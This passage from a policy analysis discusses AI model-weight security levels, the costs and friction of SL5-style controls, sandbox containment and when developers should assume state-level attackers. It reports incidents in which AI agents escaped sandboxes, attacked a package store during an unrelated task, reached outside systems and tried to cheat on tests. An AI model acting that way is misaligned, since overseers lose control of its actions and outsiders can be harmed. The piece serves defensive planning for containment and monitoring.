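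Earlier outside estimates were similar. Thiergart (2025), one of the leaders of the SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft SL5 standard, guessed in the talk *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts them at roughly SL3. It notes that Anthropic already uses at least one measure from RAND's SL4 list, allowing only approved programs to run. A company can adopt many strong measures and stay at the same level, because an attacker needs only one weak route. In April 2026, for example, an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor.

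All these ratings measure protection against theft of the weights. A developer at SL3 could have a better or worse sandbox than you would expect from its rating, and nobody has published a similar rating for containment.

### What SL5 might cost

In 2024, RAND warned that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would take immediate investment, well beyond what companies seemed likely to make. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who worked on RAND's report, gives the most concrete sum. Nevo proposes that the American government and industry jointly build full-scale SL5 data centres, which would take "tens of billions in funding". The government would own them. Small pilot sites would come first, and these could run models but not train them from scratch. Nevo thinks no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and protect it against a top-priority state operation.

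Even $20 billion would be more than 1,000 times the highest estimate for investigating the Hugging Face attack. But Nevo doesn't separate the cost of the security from the cost of the data centre. A developer already planning a large data centre would pay extra only for the added security, which could cost much less. The companies can also raise a great deal of capital. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and $20 billion is about 2.3% of that. But a valuation isn't cash, and most of the money these companies raise goes on computing.

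Keeping the two authorised people that the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires at one site around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or 8.4 full-time jobs before holidays and sickness. A frontier developer could easily pay their wages. Finding enough people who can pass the vetting is harder, because anyone without the highest clearance, including a technician repairing a machine, needs a cleared escort throughout the visit.

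Governments solve this with security clearances and remote sites, but Thiergart doubts that AI companies can do the same. American clearances take too long, many of the technical staff are not US citizens, and few leading engineers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert. Thiergart also thinks that strict compartmentalisation, where each team knows only what its own job requires, would have "prohibitive productivity costs". Thiergart gives no measurements for this, but the reasoning is plausible because researchers often solve a problem by hearing how another team solved a similar one.

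The standard's rules would also change how companies train models. It keeps each weight enclave inside one building and caps the data that can leave. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. Companies that spread a training run over several sites normally exchange updates over a fast network, so these limits could make such runs impossible. The standard lists the problem as an open question and suggests, as a speculative alternative, that sites running reinforcement learning could exchange updates once a day on drives carried between them. Thiergart asks whether a company could serve a model to customers at SL5 at all.

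A sandbox would need only part of this spending, because much of the money for buildings, vetting and suppliers goes to protecting the weights from outsiders. It would mainly need the stronger isolation, separate networks and monitoring, for which the costs at OpenAI are a better guide than Nevo's figure of tens of billions. If containing the model also requires an air gap, however, the cost of the sandbox becomes much harder to separate from the cost of protecting the weights.

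### How controls slow people down

Much of the burden of security is time people spend waiting, in delays too small to appear in any budget. If a researcher needs to run 20 half-day experiments and has to see each result before planning the next, the work takes ten working days. If every experiment also needs an approval that takes a day, the work takes 30. The researcher can do other things while waiting, but the answer arrives after six weeks instead of two.

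New software and data cause similar delays. Under the SL5 standard, anything from outside first goes into a separate staging area, where automated tools scan it for malicious content. Anything the tools flag or can't decide on stays there and may have to wait for a person to review it. A researcher who wants to try three unfamiliar packages in an afternoon could easily spend that time waiting for the first one. Loading common packages beforehand helps, but researchers at the frontier often want packages released too recently to have been included.

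Debugging gets harder too. A programmer normally changes a line, runs the program, looks at the error and tries again, perhaps dozens of times an hour. The standard bans this kind of interactive coding inside weight enclaves, where every new version needs testing and signing first. A bug that appears only when the program runs on the full model could then take days to fix. The ban doesn't apply outside the enclaves, so it mostly affects work that touches the weights directly.

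False alarms from monitoring can stop work under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts. Suppose a training run uses 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each, and three false alarms a week each stop it for four hours. The run loses 12 of the week's 168 hours, or about 7%, and the idle chips cost $1.2 million. FAI's *Data center security standards for AI*, a review by an American think tank, notes that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about when to contain a problem. It also warns that monitoring methods from ordinary companies may not keep up with the volume of data in AI systems.

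This friction gives staff a reason to assume that an alarm is false and to work around the rules, for instance by sharing one login because requesting separate ones is slow, or by bringing in a package through a connection meant for something else. These shortcuts are misconfigurations, and they can be worse than a weaker rule that everyone follows, because the security team doesn't know about them. A developer should therefore count friction as a security risk as well as an expense.

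*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff how new controls would affect their work before imposing them. It warns that proposals which ignore the cost of implementation will lead to more inertia. It suggests trying out stronger security on internal models that are more dangerous than the company's public ones, then extending it to everyone. Such a trial is also a good way to find out which controls people will evade. Controls that need no human action, such as automatically wiping a machine after each run, should come before those that need someone's approval.

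### Who bears the cost

Strict security may hinder safety researchers more than most, because it limits who can use the most capable model available and for what. Many of them study that model, by trying different kinds of safety training or looking for ways past its monitors. The SL5 standard puts interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in the weight enclaves because it needs direct access to the weights. Interpretability researchers would lose interactive coding and might also find it difficult to take large amounts of data out for analysis.

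Safety teams also make dangerous models on purpose, for example by training one to cheat or deceive to study the behaviour. *Closing the AI Security Gap* would put such models under extra security. That seems reasonable, since a sandbox should contain a model trained to deceive, but it could slow down safety research more than product development. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving safety and alignment jobs to its new environments first. A developer that moves its most profitable jobs first would make the problem worse.

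Outside evaluators have less money than the developers whose models they test, and Anthropic's practices for testers add work before and during every evaluation. Before a test that needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its limits. These requests are reasonable after what happened at Irregular, but a group with a dozen staff might spend most of a short testing period preparing the sandbox, and then run fewer tests or give up testing hacking ability altogether. Developers could prevent some of this by providing a ready-made sandbox, although evaluators would then depend on the company they are supposed to check.

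Small laboratories have a similar difficulty because many security costs don't shrink with the company. If a strong programme needs 50 specialists, they would be 1% of the staff at a company of 5,000 but half the staff at a company of 100. Anthropic could move 150 product engineers to other work for a while and stay in business, but many start-ups don't have 150 employees. Monitoring is easier on small companies because its computing cost depends on the amount of AI work. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that large developers pay for research on security tools and release the results for others to use, and Anthropic has said it will share some of its practices.

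Customers face a little inconvenience as well. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking.

### Whether state-proof security would halt frontier research

Some people who take the threat from states seriously still think it is unrealistic to design against them. They point out that a company with millions of users has to keep its models in many internet-connected data centres, and that disconnecting them would mean giving up nearly all its income. Building a separate facility for frontier training that could withstand a state would interrupt that training for months or years, and by then the company might no longer be at the frontier.

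The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives a historical example that lends this argument some support. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the F-35 fighter's intellectual property alone, and China still stole many of the plans. If a defence programme with government protection couldn't keep its secrets, a software company with open offices will probably struggle to keep its own. The claim that Claude works on classified networks is a weak answer, because copies of Claude also run in data centres that serve the public, and a thief can choose the easier target.

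The argument is weaker for sandboxes. A model under test has no customers yet, so a company can isolate the test without disconnecting its public products. It also needs to contain only the models whose behaviour it doesn't yet trust, rather than protect every copy of every model. OpenAI restarted its large training run ten days after announcing that it was on hold, with new safety and security requirements in place. The September gap showed that those requirements fell well short of protecting against a nation-state, but they were a substantial step and did not end frontier work at OpenAI.

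Nevo proposes that governments and companies develop the tools for SL5 now but adopt them only when a model needs them, and argues that developing them does not in itself slow AI progress. The SL5 Task Force similarly wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This makes the preparation much easier to accept, but it only postpones the friction of adopting SL5. A model that turns out to be dangerous during those six months would also not yet have SL5 protection.

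Partial security may be worth paying for even if SL5 is out of reach. Thiergart thinks companies can at least make attacks much more expensive. This works for protecting weights because only a few of the many possible thieves have a state's resources. A company that moves from SL2 to SL3 should be able to stop crime syndicates, even if China can still get in. A state that steals a model also has its own reasons to keep it away from criminals and terrorists.

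A sandbox faces fewer kinds of attacker, so the same argument doesn't fully apply. If the model inside can break the barrier, its thousandth copy may succeed where the first 999 failed. But each improvement reduces the number of escapes. Suppose a better virtual machine lowers the chance of escape per run from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. In 10,000 independent runs, the expected number of escapes falls from ten to 0.1. The improvement helps less if agents can pass on what they learn. It can also help more if it slows escapes, because monitors have far longer to notice an agent that needs two days to get out than one that needs two minutes.

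### The competitive argument and common rules

Developers also worry that a careful company will lose to a careless one. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI's performance on benchmark tasks now doubles at least every four months. At exactly that rate, a two-week pause leaves a developer about 8% behind a rival that carries on. OpenAI's pause probably set it back less, because other research continued. Monitoring that takes 17% of a developer's research output would matter more over time, because the loss would be continuous.

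Nevo argues that the market will not correct this by itself. If a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. The same is true of an escape that harms outsiders, because most of the damage falls on people who have no contract with the developer. A company that spends heavily on security therefore pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit, while its competitors spend their money on better models.

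Rules that apply to every developer would remove most of this disadvantage. Several of the people and companies that would be subject to such rules now support them in some form. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October, asks governments to require developers and the services that run models to secure the systems they control. Anthropic wants the whole industry to have, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

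Their support is partly self-interested. A rule that requires a large fixed investment hurts small competitors more than OpenAI or Anthropic, so governments would need to scale the requirements to the danger of the model or help smaller developers meet them. A national law would also leave foreign developers free to avoid the expense. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in August that the tools for coordinating pauses between companies and countries still had to be built. Incentives might be quicker to arrange than an international agreement. Thiergart suggests giving companies cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations once they reach a certain security level.

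Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that companies shouldn't push the frontier until they are secure against states. American developers often say they must move fast to stay ahead of China, and Harjas replies that a lead is worth little if China can steal the model that provides it. That seems right, but the conclusion is harder to accept if rivals elsewhere keep going and reach the same abilities without theft. The argument also applies mainly to model weights. For sandboxes, developers have a simpler commercial reason to spend more, since OpenAI's containment failures stopped its most advanced training twice in three months.

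## Deciding when the assumption becomes necessary

A developer willing to build a stronger sandbox still has to decide when to use it. It could assume a nation-state-level attacker for every frontier model from now on, wait until a model crosses a threshold in a test, or decide for each run based on the model and the task. OpenAI tried a version of each approach between December 2025 and August 2026.

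### Three rules in practice

In December 2025, OpenAI began planning as though every new model could reach High, the lower of its two thresholds for hacking skill. Scores on hacking puzzles had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Only two months later, in February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High.

With a rule like this, nobody has to wait for a test result or argue about what it means. But a worst-case assumption protects only the parts of a sandbox whose designers apply it. The December plan dealt mostly with customers who might misuse the models, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have applied the assumption to all its own research systems, such as the package store.

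In August OpenAI followed a threshold rule, pausing some work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a developer slowing work on a model specifically over hacking concerns. A threshold concentrates spending on the models that need it, but it is hard to set. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, points out that people keep finding new flaws and fixing old ones, so what counts as an "advanced" ability keeps changing.

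The July incident is good evidence against waiting for the Critical level. OpenAI's agents reached the internet a month before the company had placed any model at that level, and Astra was not involved. According to the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk from a High model before release, and from a Critical model during development as well. High models also need "appropriate security controls" during development, but this is a looser requirement. Because much of a sandbox's use comes before release, the stricter requirement should apply during development from the High level.

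By 18 August OpenAI was grading its runs. The table sets out the rule.

| Model | Hacking work | Other work with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, or a model specialised for hacking | Strictest safeguards | Strictest safeguards, with monitoring of all Astra's tool use |
| Other models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Strictest safeguards | Monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations |
| Weaker models | Strictest safeguards | The ordinary baseline |

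A run gets the strictest safeguards if either the model or the task is dangerous. This is much better than grading by task alone, because a harmless task is a poor guide to what a capable model will do. In May an agent attacked the package store while filling in a spreadsheet, and in September another got out to a chatbot during an information search. The middle row of the table still looks weak for the same reason. GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to attack the surrounding systems in simulated hacking tests, and it might do so in ordinary work too. The rule also doesn't depend on how many copies are running or whether they can share what they learn.

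In practice, the first two rules increasingly lead to the same decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, says that OpenAI treats a single test of a model's ability as a lower bound and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. As models improve, a developer can rule out less. Most of OpenAI's flagship models after Astra will probably also be Critical, so for them it makes little difference whether the company assumes the worst or waits for the test. The choice of rule matters more for cheaper models and for developers some months behind.

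### The attacker in developers' frameworks and EU rules

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a framework for managing severe risks. Their security commitments mostly concern theft of model weights, and the attackers they identify are usually not states.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, promised to pause development if the protections for the next safety level weren't ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 version had a standard called ASL-3, under which Anthropic would check that a model was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal its weights. Anthropic rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary, says the company thought it might be unable to meet the higher levels alone, partly because RAND considered robust protection against states "currently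 not possible". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, provides for regular risk reports. In its August report, Anthropic said openly that state attackers with new zero-days were out of scope.

Google DeepMind requires "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* defines this level as RAND's SL2 plus extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, both of which RAND places in OC3. DeepMind's September 2025 version also included SL4, which RAND intends to stop ordinary state operations. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that DeepMind reserved SL4 for models that could fully automate the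 work of any Google team improving AI. DeepMind thus tied protection against states to a model's skill at AI research, while a sandbox designer cares more about the model's skill at hacking.

OpenAI does not name an outside attacker in its governance framework. It lists sandboxing models, with outgoing connections restricted by default, as a commitment under insider threats. A model does belong under that heading, but the commitment does not specify how strong the sandbox must be, and the environment that failed in July was a sandbox with restricted connections.

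The EU's AI Act is no more specific about the attacker. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models, including by having testers attack them, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the article doesn't specify which attackers that cybersecurity must withstand.

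A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, goes further. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers their protections should stop. These have to include insiders, outsiders who are not states, and any other attackers the company expects given what its models can do now and will be able to do soon, so a state counts only if the company expects one. A developer whose model can find zero-days would struggle to argue that no state wants to steal it, but the goal is still about preventing theft. The code also treats a model that might copy itself out as a form of insider threat and calls for sandboxing, but it doesn't specify how skilled a model the sandbox should hold.

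Another part of the code could matter more for deciding when to adopt the assumption. According to the extract that METR reproduces, signatories define measurable levels of danger for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI has three levels for hacking, and the highest uses the same wording as the Critical threshold. Astra has met that threshold, so it appears to have reached OpenAI's highest level. Unless OpenAI adds a fourth, it has no agreed point at which further gains in hacking ability would require a stronger sandbox.

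### Construction takes longer than the warning

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026, sets a target date of 2028 or 2029 because buildings, hardware and staff take about two to four years to arrange. Chip makers, for example, have to include security features before they send a design to the factory, so a developer that asks for the features once the chips are on sale has to wait for a later generation.

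The building's design also depends on which threats the developer decides early on to defend against. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the physical requirements depend on whether the developer is worried only about theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage and "autonomy threats", meaning threats from the model itself. A developer that plans only for theft could find after construction that its building is unsuitable for containing a model.

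If a model's hacking skill doubles every four months and construction takes 24 months, skill doubles six times before the building opens, a 64-fold increase. The best published estimate of growth is slightly slower. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take an expert. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

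| Source of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| The illustration above | 4 months | 64-fold |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | About 34-fold |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | About 19-fold |
| UK AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 8-fold |

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the figure from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. Lyptus's study used ten security professionals and measured the tasks that models complete half the time. UK AISI's estimate doesn't depend much on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or 58-fold to 28-fold growth.

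These numbers measure the length of tasks, not skill at breaking through barriers. Containing a model that can manage tasks 34 times as long does not require a barrier 34 times as strong, and some barriers, such as the absence of a network cable, may hold however long the model works. UK AISI also warns that its curve is not a forecast.

Even so, recent forecasts have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. UK AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. A 34-fold increase, to about nine hours, should have taken until September 2027. But Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, with the same token limit. Six tasks are a small sample, and some of the task lengths are guesses at how long a human would take. However, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos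 cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which combines about 15 hacking benchmarks, also puts Mythos Preview ahead of the earlier trend, by around seven months. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about hacking risks could become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

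A threshold test doesn't leave enough time for construction. OpenAI released its first High model in February 2026 and six months later couldn't rule out Critical for Astra. If it had started a 24-month project when it reached High, the building would have opened about 18 months too late. Scores don't always give earlier warning either, because they can jump from one model to the next, as they did from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra on UK AISI's Zero Energy range.

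The developer also needs a sandbox for the threshold test itself, and has to choose it before knowing the result. That sandbox should suit the level above the one the developer expects, whichever rule applies afterwards.

### When the expected loss justifies the cost

Suppose a developer is considering a facility that would contain a model with a state's hacking skill. The facility is worth building if

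*chance of an escape × share of escapes prevented × loss from an escape > cost.*

As an example with invented figures, the facility might cost $200 million and prevent half of serious escapes, each of which would cause a $10 billion loss. It would then save an average of $5 billion for every escape that would have happened without it. The facility is worth building if the chance of a serious escape without it, over its planned lifetime, is above $200 million divided by $5 billion, or 4%. If the loss is $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.4%.

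| Loss from an escape | Chance of an escape that would justify $200 million |
|---|---|
| $15 million (the highest estimate for investigating the Hugging Face attack) | None, because even a certain escape justifies only $7.5 million |
| $1 billion (severe harm, in OpenAI's governance framework) | 40% |
| $10 billion | 4% |
| $100 billion | 0.4% |

The largest loss in the table is more than 6,000 times the smallest. Engineers might disagree about the cost by a factor of three, or about the share prevented by a factor of five, but those differences matter much less. Two people who agree about the model's skill can still reach opposite conclusions if one imagines another incident like the one at Hugging Face and the other imagines an attack that shuts down hospitals and power stations. The escapes of 2026 did little lasting damage, which is some evidence for smaller losses, but those agents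 were mostly trying to cheat on a test.

The formula uses the average loss per escape, but losses vary widely. Suppose 90% of escapes cost $15 million, 9% cost $1 billion and 1% cost $100 billion. The average is about $1.1 billion, and the worst 1% accounts for about 90% of it. The facility is then worth building if the chance of an escape is above 36%. If the worst kind makes up 2% of escapes instead of 1%, the threshold falls to about 19%. A handful of incidents is too few to distinguish 1% from 2%, so the dispute is likely to continue for some time.

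The chance and the loss also have to refer to the same kind of event. After 2026, it would be reasonable to think another escape is likely. But multiplying that high chance by the loss from a catastrophe would exaggerate the benefit, because most escapes are not catastrophes.

Estimates of the share of escapes the facility would prevent need more scrutiny than they usually get. Misconfigurations caused several of the failures in 2026, and a strong building does not by itself correct a wrong setting. If the facility would prevent only a tenth of escapes, the threshold for a $10 billion loss rises from 4% to 20%. By the same arithmetic, cheaper measures should come first. If routine checks cost $10 million and prevent 30% of escapes, they are worth doing when the chance of a $10 billion escape is above 0.33%. If the facility then prevents half of the remaining escapes, its own threshold rises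 from 4% to about 5.7%, so the checks only slightly weaken the case for building it.

The answer also depends on whose losses count, since most of the harm from a serious escape would fall on outsiders. If the developer would bear only 5% of a $10 billion loss, or $500 million, it would be in its own interest to build the facility only if it thought the chance of an escape was above 80%. A government counting everyone's losses would want the facility built if the chance was above 4%. If the chance is between 4% and 80%, a company acting in its own interest will not build a facility that society needs.

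### Building now or waiting

The main reason to build early is that a developer that lacks a facility it needs may let out a program or a copy of a model that nobody can get back, while one that builds a facility it doesn't need has only wasted money. Even an unneeded facility might have some use. Nevo suggests that small pilot sites could run sensitive work for government customers and, in an emergency, hold models that turn out to be dangerous only after training.

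There are also good reasons to wait. Designs become outdated quickly in this field. A developer that relied entirely on hardened virtual machines in early 2026 would have learned in October that OpenAI's agents could escape from some of them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is still a preliminary draft. It doesn't yet include measures for misaligned models, and it leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state. A developer that starts building now has to guess at the answers and might have to pay to rebuild later.

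Waiting could also save money, since AI should reduce the cost of finding flaws and proving software correct. If the $200 million facility would cost 30% less in a year, waiting would save $60 million. Suppose the facility would prevent half of escapes, and an escape would cause a $10 billion loss. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of an escape during that year, without the facility, is below 1.2%. For a $100 billion loss, the limit is 0.12%.

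Isolation may cost less later for a different reason. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* focuses mainly on a company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would earn more of its money from what its models discover internally and less from selling access, so cutting a model off from customers would lose it a smaller share of its income. This is a reason to delay disconnecting the models, but not to delay building the facility where they will run.

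A developer that gets a late warning can also stop, as OpenAI did for two weeks. But if the facility takes 24 months to build, pausing that long would put the company far behind its competitors, and its managers would be under great pressure to find a reason to continue. Anthropic rewrote its policy after deciding that it might not be able to meet the higher security levels alone. A promise to stop if unprepared is believable when preparation takes weeks, but much less so when it takes two years.

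### Preparing early and switching on later

A developer can avoid much of this dilemma by paying early only for the parts of the facility that take longest to build. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it will discover in 24 months that it needs the facility. It can build everything now for $200 million. It can wait and spend the $200 million only if the need arises, but it would then be exposed for another 24 months. Or it can spend $40 million now on the slow parts and, if the need arises, spend another $180 million and be ready six months later. If the facility is needed, this third option costs $20 million more in total than the others because some of the early work will need redoing.

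| Choice | Expected spending | Expected months of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | $200 million | 0 |
| Prepare the slow parts | $94 million | 1.8 |
| Wait | $60 million | 7.2 |

Preparing costs $34 million more than waiting and removes 5.4 months of exposure, so it is the better choice if the facility would prevent more than about $6 million in expected losses per month of exposure. Above about $59 million a month, building everything now is better still. If an escape would cost $10 billion and the facility would prevent half of escapes, these thresholds are equivalent to monthly escape probabilities of about 0.13% and 1.2%. For a $100 billion loss, both probabilities are one-tenth as high.

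The advantage of preparing depends on the developer being unsure whether it will need the facility. If the chance of needing it is 80% instead of 30%, building everything now is already better once a month of exposure costs more than about $3.3 million. A company whose models have reached the Critical level has much less doubt about this than it had a year ago.

Many parts of a strong sandbox divide naturally into preparation and use.

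| Part | Prepare early | Switch on later |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Secure a site and power, and lay out separate networks | Remove the outside connections |
| Chips | Agree security features with the maker before the design is final | Run the protected models only on those chips |
| Staff | Vet and train enough people | Require two people to be present |
| Packages and web pages | Collect and screen a large offline library | Block every other source |
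| Research software | Make it work without outside logging or login services | Move the training runs inside |

The work in the last two rows needs no construction, and developers tend to neglect such work. A building without outside connections is of little use if the training software fails when it can't reach an outside login service. The developer could find such problems by running an ordinary model in the closed configuration for a few days every few months. These tests would also show whether the SL5 Task Force's aim of switching to SL5 within six months is realistic for that company.

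Six months is still a long time at the pace of 2026. OpenAI went from its first High model to its doubts about Astra in that time. A developer that needs six months to switch should therefore start at the level below the one it is worried about. Developers have done similar things before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began building its ASL-3 protections while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't yet need them. They were ready for the release of Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post it updated in April 2026, introduced "tracked capability levels" below its critical ones. One of them, in the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, concerns stealth and situational awareness, or how well a model can hide what it does and understand its own circumstances.

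Some protections can be set up so quickly that there is little reason to leave them for a later stage. OpenAI began requiring micro virtual machines the day after it discovered the July intrusion. A locked room with two disconnected servers, where each new model could spend its first days, should also take far less time to set up than a data centre.
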